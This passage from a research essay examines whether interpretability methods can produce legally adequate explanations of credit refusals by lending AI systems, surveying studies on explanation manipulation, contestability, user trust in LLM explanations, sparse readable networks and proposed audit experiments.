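Sharma and colleagues attribute the difference to redundancy among the inputs. If an applicant's postcode reveals most of what her income does, a model can rely on either one with little loss of accuracy. When all the inputs are independent, this kind of manipulation always changes the model's accuracy. Payment histories are likely to be vulnerable because rent, salary and shopping carry overlapping information.

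The researchers present no evidence that anyone has done this. Whether it would break the law may depend on timing. If a lender chooses a model because its explanation is convenient and then uses it to make decisions, the explanation is true of the process the lender "actually applied", though it may hide that one input stands in for another. If the lender searches for the model only after a complaint, the explanation is false because it describes a model that never assessed the applicant.

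### Limiting the company's choice

Sharma and colleagues suggest registering an analysis plan in advance, provided it covers all the models and settings that an automatic search could try. A lender could similarly commit to an explanation method and a reference group before it receives any applications. That would stop it from tailoring the explanation to a particular complaint, but the lender could still choose a plan that favours it in general.

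They also propose that an auditor with the original data train many plausible models and plot how important the disputed input is in each. If the lender's reported figure is far from the rest, she has grounds for suspicion but not proof of manipulation, because her models may be unrepresentative.

Bordt and colleagues argue that an auditor who can run the model should ignore the company's explanations and test the model's decisions. For example, she could compare refusal rates between groups on records she chose. Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, argues more generally that being able to run a model at will is both necessary and sufficient for trusting it, while interpretability is neither. He points out that doctors trust electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work.

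This advice is good for most of what a regulator would want to check first. It is less convincing for checking whether an encoder inferred illness from pharmacy payments, because changing the inputs may not settle that. Shen accepts that interpretability can help when people haven't fully specified what they want from a model. Bordt and colleagues also say that researchers still need to establish what an auditor can learn by running a model. A refused applicant usually can't run the lender's model, so she depends on what the lender tells her.

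### What could overturn a refusal

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) cites legal scholars who derive the right to an explanation from the right to contest a decision. If they are right, an explanation should help someone show that a decision was wrong. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) proves that common explanations provide only weak grounds for doing so.

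Suppose a lender tells an applicant that it would have approved her loan if she had earned £100 more. She might reply that it should treat such similar people alike. Even if she is right, this shows only that the model is wrong about one of them, and the mistake could be approving the person who earns more. The proofs cover three methods and assume that her intuition is correct. Under certain conditions, counterfactuals and Anchors can reveal a wrong decision somewhere near her case. LIME can reveal only that the model's estimated probability is wrong somewhere nearby.

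Freiesleben and colleagues describe three kinds of evidence that would strengthen a loan applicant's case. One is evidence that the lender had the wrong data. The toy applicant's income is one standard deviation above average, so if the lender had recorded it as average, correcting the record would raise her score from 0 to 1. To find such errors, people would need to see their data and test the model on corrected versions. She could also offer relevant evidence that the model did not use, just as a student accused of cheating might show early drafts of an essay.

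The remaining kind is disagreement between equally good models. Suppose the lender repeats its training 100 times with different random seeds and other equally defensible settings, and 30 of the resulting models would accept her while 70 would refuse. Whichever answer is correct, at least 30 models are wrong about her. The disagreement shows that the result depended partly on arbitrary choices, which seems a good reason for a human to review it. It doesn't mean there is a 30 per cent chance that her refusal was wrong, because the 30 models that accepted her may be the mistaken ones. Repeating the training many times would be expensive with a large encoder.

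None of this evidence requires reading the network's internal states. But the framework deliberately takes the lender's aims as given and tests only whether the lender judged her correctly by its own standards. A lender could correctly predict that she would default and still break the law by using her health to make the prediction. Reading the network's internal states might help prove that it did.

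### What people do with explanations

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested whether explanations help people notice a language model's mistakes. They recruited high-school graduates and showed each of them eight problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam that were meant to be too hard for them to solve themselves. The model got four problems right and four wrong, and participants earned a bonus for correctly judging which answers were right.

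Each of five groups had 25 people. One group saw only the model's answers. The other four groups also saw, respectively, the model's written reasoning, a summary of that reasoning, an argument that the answer was right, and arguments for and against the answer. The table gives percentages.

| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly overall |
|---|---|---|---|
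| Answer only | 60.4 | 54.2 | 53.8 |
| Written reasoning | 75.0 | 54.0 | 60.4 |
| Summary of reasoning | 66.0 | 51.0 | 56.2 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0 | 58.0 | 58.3 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7 | 46.9 | 60.4 |

Palod and colleagues' figures don't quite support their conclusion that only the two-sided arguments improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. People who saw the summary also accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than people who saw only the answer, though the differences were smaller. Each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so the standard error of a difference between two groups is about 7 percentage points, and the drop from 54.2% to 46.9% could easily be chance. Two-sided explanations are promising but need a larger trial.

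Another result from the experiment is more worrying for the law. People rated the one-sided argument as helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer in 83 per cent of cases, compared with 56.5 per cent for the written reasoning, even though a different model wrote that argument after seeing the answer. An applicant's satisfaction with an explanation is therefore poor evidence that it describes what the lender's model did.

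Other experiments found that explanations affect trust more reliably than they affect accuracy. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that explanations made people rely more on a language model's correct and incorrect answers alike. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) covers 6,400 trials and, judging from its statistics, about 320 participants. The type of explanation had no significant effect on accuracy (p = 0.44), but it had a small effect on how often people followed the AI's prediction (p = 0.03), accounting for about 3 per cent of the variation. People followed the AI more when they saw a neutral or mildly persuasive explanation than when they saw the prediction alone, and the increase tapered off for extremely persuasive explanations.

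In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), 48 people made parole decisions with the help of statements about bias, which the researchers simulated with a random number generator. The experiment can show how people respond to being told about bias, but not whether they would notice if a statement were false.

These studies mostly put people in the role of AI users. Even in a loan experiment, *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), participants decided whether to approve other people's applications. None of the experiments followed refused applicants to see whether an explanation helped them challenge the decision successfully. None showed people a reading of internal states or tested an encoder trained without labels. Palod and colleagues come closest, because language models learn mostly without labels,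 but their participants saw only text.

### Four kinds of method and the five requirements

The table compares the main kinds of method with the five requirements drawn from the legal texts. None of the interpretation experiments behind it used a lender's encoder, so the entries for features, circuits and verbalizers rely on evidence from other networks, mainly language models.

| Requirement | Attribution | Features | Circuits | Verbalizers |
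|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. About this decision | Yes, if it explains the score. Explaining only the representation can mislead. | Only if editing the feature in her own record changes the score. | Yes. Each attribution graph covers one input. | Uncertain. The state described may not have affected the decision. |
| 2. True of the process used | Can be exact for a linear scorer, but depends on the method and the reference case. | Partly. Names can miss cases, and dictionaries differ between training runs. | Partly. Edits confirmed some steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but the graphs omit much of the computation. | Not sentence by sentence. In one study, the source text contradicted or failed to support 61 to 93 per cent of claims. |
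| 3. Understandable to her | Probably, if there are few inputs and they have familiar names. | A short name is easy to read but may be wrong. | No. An expert needs hours for a short prompt. | Easy to read, but fluent explanations can also increase trust in wrong answers. |
| 4. Helps her contest it | Weakly. LIME can reveal only an inaccuracy somewhere near her case. | Possibly, if edits confirm that a feature for illness lowered her score. | Possibly, by showing how the model used an inferred illness. | Only as a lead for other tests. |
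| 5. Others can check it | Yes, if they can run the model and know the method and reference case. | Only with access to activations, and a second dictionary may disagree. | Only with access to weights and activations, and at a high cost in expert time. | Only with access to activations. Reconstruction tests the description as a whole. |

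## Research that would make internal explanations fit for legal use

None of the four kinds of method meets all five requirements, and the field's research agendas weren't written with those requirements in mind. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reviews the field's unsolved problems but mentions the GDPR's right to an explanation only briefly, as something better methods might help to enforce. Orgad and colleagues want to judge interpretability research by whether it leads someone to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. Their list of audiences ranges from developers to auditors, but it doesn't cover a refused applicant, who neither built the system nor uses it.

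An explanation that she, a lender and a court could all rely on would require progress on six problems.

### Error bars for competing readings

If several interpretations of an encoder pass the same tests, researchers can either add enough information or constraints to leave only one, or report how much the interpretations disagree.

Dates are the obvious auxiliary variable for a bank to use. Theorems show that auxiliary variables can identify hidden factors under suitable assumptions, but no one has yet shown that payment records come close enough to those assumptions. The best results on features so far concern their stability. For example, Gerasimov and colleagues found that many features recur in nearly every training run.

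Error bars on internal explanations would be useful sooner. In the toy lender, rotating the axes changes what each unit contributes but not the effect of overdrafts, so an expert could testify about overdrafts but not about a unit. With a real encoder, she might find that an inferred illness changed the applicant's score by anything from −0.4 to +0.1, depending on how the encoder is interpreted. She would then have to say she can't tell whether it counted against the applicant.

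Researchers can test such ranges on networks with planted mechanisms. If an expert states a 90 per cent range for each of 200 networks, about 180 of the ranges should contain the true effect, though 172 to 188 would be within ordinary sampling error. The ranges must also be narrow enough to be useful, because a range from −100 to +100 would always be right. They should account for differences between methods as well as between random seeds, because ten dictionaries could all miss the same rare illness, and their agreement would make the expert overconfident.

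### The part an explanation leaves out

Dictionaries of features leave a lot out. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment that replaced some of GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million features. GPT-4 then predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10 per cent of the computing power used to train GPT-4. A larger dictionary reduces the error, but in the extreme case it has one feature per example, and a feature that only identifies one applicant doesn't explain the network's decision about that applicant.

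The most hopeful finding, reported by Sharkey and colleagues, is that a linear formula can predict much of the size and direction of a dictionary's error from the original activation. Dictionaries therefore seem to miss some structure systematically, and a better method might capture it.

A lender can tolerate some error in an explanation if it can show that the error didn't change the decision. Suppose the features account for 1.1 points of an applicant's score and the unexplained remainder lowers it by 0.1, to 1. If the lender approves loans at 1.5, it would have refused her with or without the remainder. If it approves them at 1.05, the explained part alone would have got her the loan, so the explanation leaves out whatever brought her score below the threshold.

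A small remainder can still contain large effects that mostly cancel. An inferred illness might lower the score by 0.6 while something else in the remainder raises it by 0.5. An auditor should also train a probe to detect illness from the remainders of many customers. If the probe succeeds, she should edit the remainder along the probe's direction and rerun the scorer.

A method would pass if, for nearly all refusals not used to develop it, the explained part alone led to the same decision and the remainder contained no usable information about a protected trait. It should report any other refusal as one it can't explain.

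### From the representation to the decision

An encoder can represent information about an illness that the scorer never uses. Hu and colleagues point out the same problem in neuroscience. Researchers can use activity across much of the visual system to tell what category of object a person is looking at, but only some of that activity predicts how the person will categorise the object.

Lamsiyah and colleagues grade the evidence that a model uses a feature. They rate it as weak if the feature is merely active alongside the behaviour, and moderate if a targeted edit has the predicted effect. Stronger evidence also includes tests on inputs that differ only in the relevant meaning, controls for reconstruction error, and tests of other routes through the network.

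Researchers have rarely collected such evidence outside a few kinds of model. In early 2025, Sharkey and colleagues wrote that the vast majority of mechanistic research had covered one family of image models and two families of text models. The closest results for a decision come from two studies that did not use a lender's encoder. Kauffmann and colleagues gave an exact formula for linear scorers, and Guo and colleagues used gradients to predict the effects of edits.

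When the encoder comes from an outside supplier, part of the problem has a simple solution. With each representation, the supplier could send a table that divides every number among the applicant's named inputs. For the toy applicant, whose representation is (2, 1), the table would be:

| | Overdrafts | Income |
|---|---|---|
| First number (2) | 1 | 1 |
| Second number (1) | 1 | 0 |

The lender then applies its own weights, 1 and −1, to the rows. Overdrafts get 1 − 1 = 0 and income gets 1 − 0 = 1, which is correct. This works without the supplier seeing the scorer or the lender seeing the encoder's weights. The AI Act will require a written agreement between them, which could include such a table.

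This is exact only for a linear scorer, and even then the result depends on how the supplier divides up each number. It also links the score to payments, not to anything the encoder inferred from them. To show that an inference mattered, a researcher would have to predict how far editing the inferred state will move the score for applicants she hasn't yet examined, and what should stay the same. She would then make the edits and count how often she was right.

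### Verbalizers that know when to abstain

A verbalizer would be far more useful if the answers it gave with 80 per cent confidence were right 80 per cent of the time. Torrielli and colleagues measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy for four activation oracles. The gap was 56 to 78 percentage points when the oracles rated their own confidence, and 6 to 18 points at the default setting when the researchers used agreement between repeated answers instead. They could tune the method with only five secret words whose answers they knew.

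When the researchers scored a fixed list of candidate words, the more confident half of every oracle's answers was right at least nine times out of ten, so an auditor could discard the rest. But accuracy varied by a factor of about ten from one secret word to another, so an oracle with good average accuracy may still be unreliable about illness.

Self-reported confidence may be useful in some models. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) studied models that could decline to answer a question. Their stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance (0.53 to 0.60, where 0.5 is chance), while calibrated confidence scored 0.63 to 0.75. But stated confidence helped predict when the models would decline, even after the researchers controlled for calibrated confidence. Training could perhaps build on that signal, though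 it may not carry over to an oracle that reads another model's activations.

The biggest gap is that the secret-word game left out cases where there is nothing to find. Suppose an encoder registers illness for 20 of 1,000 applicants, and a verbalizer detects it in 90 per cent of those 20 but also reports it for 5 per cent of the other 980. The verbalizer would report illness correctly 18 times and wrongly 49 times, so about three in four of its reports of illness would be false.

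A fair test would therefore include many cases without the concept, in realistic proportions, and let the verbalizer answer "can't tell". It would also set separate limits for false reports of illness and false denials. To show with 95 per cent confidence that one of these error rates is below 5 per cent, the verbalizer would have to give 59 independent answers of that type (reports or denials) without a mistake, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. It would also have to give definite answers often enough to be useful.

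### Networks built to be readable

The problems so far come from trying to interpret networks that nobody designed to be interpretable. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI changed the network instead. They trained small language models on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

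They then looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task had 12 parts and 9 connections. One neuron detected a quotation mark, another registered whether it was single or double, and an attention head carried that information to the end of the text.

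The best evidence for one explanation of a circuit was a failure that the explanation predicted. According to the explanation, the model judged how deeply a list was nested by averaging a signal over the preceding text, so a long list should dilute the signal and cause mistakes. Long lists did dilute the signal and cause mistakes, and they also caused mistakes in ordinary models of similar ability.

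Gao and colleagues estimate that models made readable through sparsity need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, in training and in use, as ordinary models of the same ability. They haven't managed to keep the models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. They chose the three circuits they studied most closely because those circuits seemed simple, and each took a researcher about a day.

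*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) applies the idea to single weights. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, unlike in ordinary models. The restriction to nonzero weights matters because a weight of zero is trivial to explain.

A bank might be able to afford the extra training if its encoder is small. If an ordinary encoder takes an hour to train, a sparse one of equal quality might take between four days and six weeks on the same machine. The bank could also keep its existing encoder and train a sparse model alongside it, with maps that translate between the two. Gao and colleagues tried this on a small language model. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated the change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely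 to write the other kind of mark. A second edit had a weaker effect. They suggest training such a pair on a single important task, and credit decisions would be a natural choice.

Another approach gives the network named concepts from the start. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) describes a language model that can trace each word it produces to the prompt, to human concepts and to its training data. The company says the model performs within range of models trained on two to seven times as much data. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses models of many sizes to measure how a built-in concept module affects performance as computing power grows. Guide Labs says ability and interpretability improved together over a thousandfold range of computing power.

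Those are the developer's own claims, and a concept may not mean only what its name suggests. A score named "income" could match income on the labelled examples and also carry information about illness. An informal forum post about the model, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objects that training the concepts to match human labels could make the model look interpretable even if those concepts don't drive its decisions. The post's author was unsure of the details, but the worry is reasonable.

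To settle this for lending, researchers could train a readable encoder and an ordinary one on the same records and compare how well they predict defaults, both with equal computing power and with as much as each needs. They should then edit each named concept to see whether the prediction changes as the name implies, and check whether anyone can predict illness from the scores for other concepts. A small loss of accuracy might be acceptable if the readable encoder passes these tests.

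### Checks that outsiders can repeat

A lender that tests its own explanations has a conflict of interest. Overstated claims about interpretability are already a problem. In 2023, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told a committee of the UK House of Lords that recent advances had resolved the "black box" problem. Sharkey and colleagues quote this claim, call it false, and say that companies have used the field's modest progress to lobby against regulation.

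Lan and colleagues propose an open platform where researchers would post replications, failed experiments and criticisms of published work at any time, and where useful practices would gradually become guidelines. They also want software to track which assumptions each claim depends on and flag the claim if one proves false. As a precedent, they cite a standard in biology that lists the minimum information researchers must report about a gene-activity experiment so that others can interpret and repeat it.

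An equivalent list for a disputed loan could include:

- the exact version of the encoder and scorer, the layer examined and the comparison customers
- every method and setting the expert tried, including those that found nothing
- results on randomly chosen applicants, not just the one in dispute
- results on a copy of the network with random weights
- the edits that tested the explanation, and the size of the unexplained remainder

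Some researchers worry that standards would discourage new ideas, or think that a method's practical success is proof enough. Lan and colleagues reply that guidelines can be minimal and open to revision, and that someone still has to define success. Their platform is only a proposal, and they acknowledge that it depends on attracting active users. It also wouldn't give anyone access to a lender's private encoder.

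Orgad and colleagues say that verifying claims about a model is largely an unsolved problem when access to the model's details is limited. But the EU's procedure for trade secrets offers a starting point for individual refusals, because it already lets an authority or court see protected information.

In a workable version, the lender might deposit a cryptographic hash of each model it uses with the authority before any dispute. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes. The lender would also store each applicant's record and representation, which takes little space, since 192 numbers take up less than a kilobyte. If an applicant complained, a court-appointed expert would file a plan for the analysis, check the model against its hash and run the tests on the lender's own computers. The court would see the full results, and the applicant would get a short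 account. The hash check would stop the lender from substituting a better-looking model after the complaint, although the lender could still have chosen one in advance.

Two teams should test the procedure by following it separately on the same sealed models and checking whether they reach the same conclusions. Some of the models must contain planted faults, because two teams that never reported finding anything would also always agree.

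### The case for spending the effort elsewhere

Some critics would rather not fund most of this work. Sharkey and colleagues discuss Maya Krishnan's objection that fairness and safety may have solutions that look nothing like interpretability. In her view, the field's focus on interpretability amounts to "characterizing one possible solution as the problem itself". Cynthia Rudin, as Orgad and colleagues summarise her position, argues that researchers should stop explaining opaque models after the fact and instead build models that people can understand.

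Rudin's advice seems sound where a simple model does nearly as well. Nubank's encoder improved default prediction only slightly. If a scorecard with named factors performs only that much worse, a lender can avoid most of the problems above by using one. Revolut's gains over its baseline were much larger, so the loss in performance will vary between lenders.

Behavioural testing also takes fewer resources and already works for many questions, such as whether a model refuses one group too often. Orgad and colleagues cite a benchmark on which instructions and further training often control language models better than interpretability methods do, even though access to the internals should help with this task.

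Defenders reply that a young field needs time. Sharkey and colleagues think interpretability methods could help without outperforming the alternatives, as long as they come close or add something when combined with them. Others defend curiosity-driven research because nobody can predict which techniques will prove useful.

That argument supports basic research, but it is a poor reason to let a lender rely on the results now. For new credit systems, readable models and behavioural tests should get funding first. The case for funding work on reading internal states is strongest where a lender already uses an opaque encoder and someone suspects that it has inferred a trait the lender isn't allowed to use. Even there, researchers should have to show that the method can answer questions that behavioural tests can't.

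### An experiment for the lender

Researchers could test this with invented customers. Each would have an income, spending habits and a state of health, which together generate a payment history. This would avoid exposing anyone's medical data, and the researchers would know the true income, habits and health behind every record.

The researchers would then train 120 small lending systems, each with a linear scorer and an encoder trained to predict hidden payments. Every encoder would contain an estimate of illness. In 60 systems, the scorer would use that estimate to lower the score. In the other 60, medical payments would lower the score only because they add to total spending or to regular commitments. The researchers could build both mechanisms with InterpBench's method of training a network to follow a chosen circuit. They would also rotate each representation and adjust the scorer to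 match, so that no single unit revealed which mechanism the system used.

One team would get full access to the systems' internals. A second team could only run the systems on records it chose or altered, for example by replacing a payment to a clinic with an equal payment to a furniture shop on the same date. Neither team would know how many systems used illness. Each team would state, for one refused applicant per system, whether an inferred illness lowered her score and by how much, or say that it couldn't tell.

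The thresholds are a matter of judgement, but a reasonable standard for an internal explanation would be:

1. *It is true.* The team makes no mistake about illness in 60 answers of each kind, which puts both error rates below 5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. If it abstains, the researchers build more systems, and it fails if it abstains on more than a fifth of them.
2. *It is about this applicant.* The team's 90 per cent ranges contain the true effect on her score about 90 per cent of the time, and the unexplained remainder doesn't change the decision.
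3. *Others can check it.* A separate team that follows the same written plan reaches the same conclusions.
4. *It adds something.* The team answers questions that the behavioural team gets wrong or can't answer.

If the behavioural team did just as well, lenders and regulators should use its method, because it needs less access and less expert time.

A second stage would test whether the explanations help people. Participants would play refused applicants and earn money for challenging flawed refusals. Half the refusals would be sound, and half would rest on a wrongly recorded income or an inferred illness. Each of four groups would read one type of account, either the explanation that passed the first stage, a counterfactual, a short American-style list of reasons, or a fluent but false account. With 400 people in each group making one decision each, the experiment would have about an 80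 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 10 percentage points between two groups. The explanation from the first stage would pass if its readers challenged more of the flawed refusals than the other groups did, without challenging more of the sound ones.

It would make sense to try the method on a real lender's encoder, where nobody knows the right answers, only after it had worked on invented customers. The team would predict how scores should change after specific edits and corrected records, file the predictions with the regulator, and then run the tests on refused applicants chosen at random. If the predictions were wrong, the lender should not use the method to explain refusals, however well it had done in the earlier tests.
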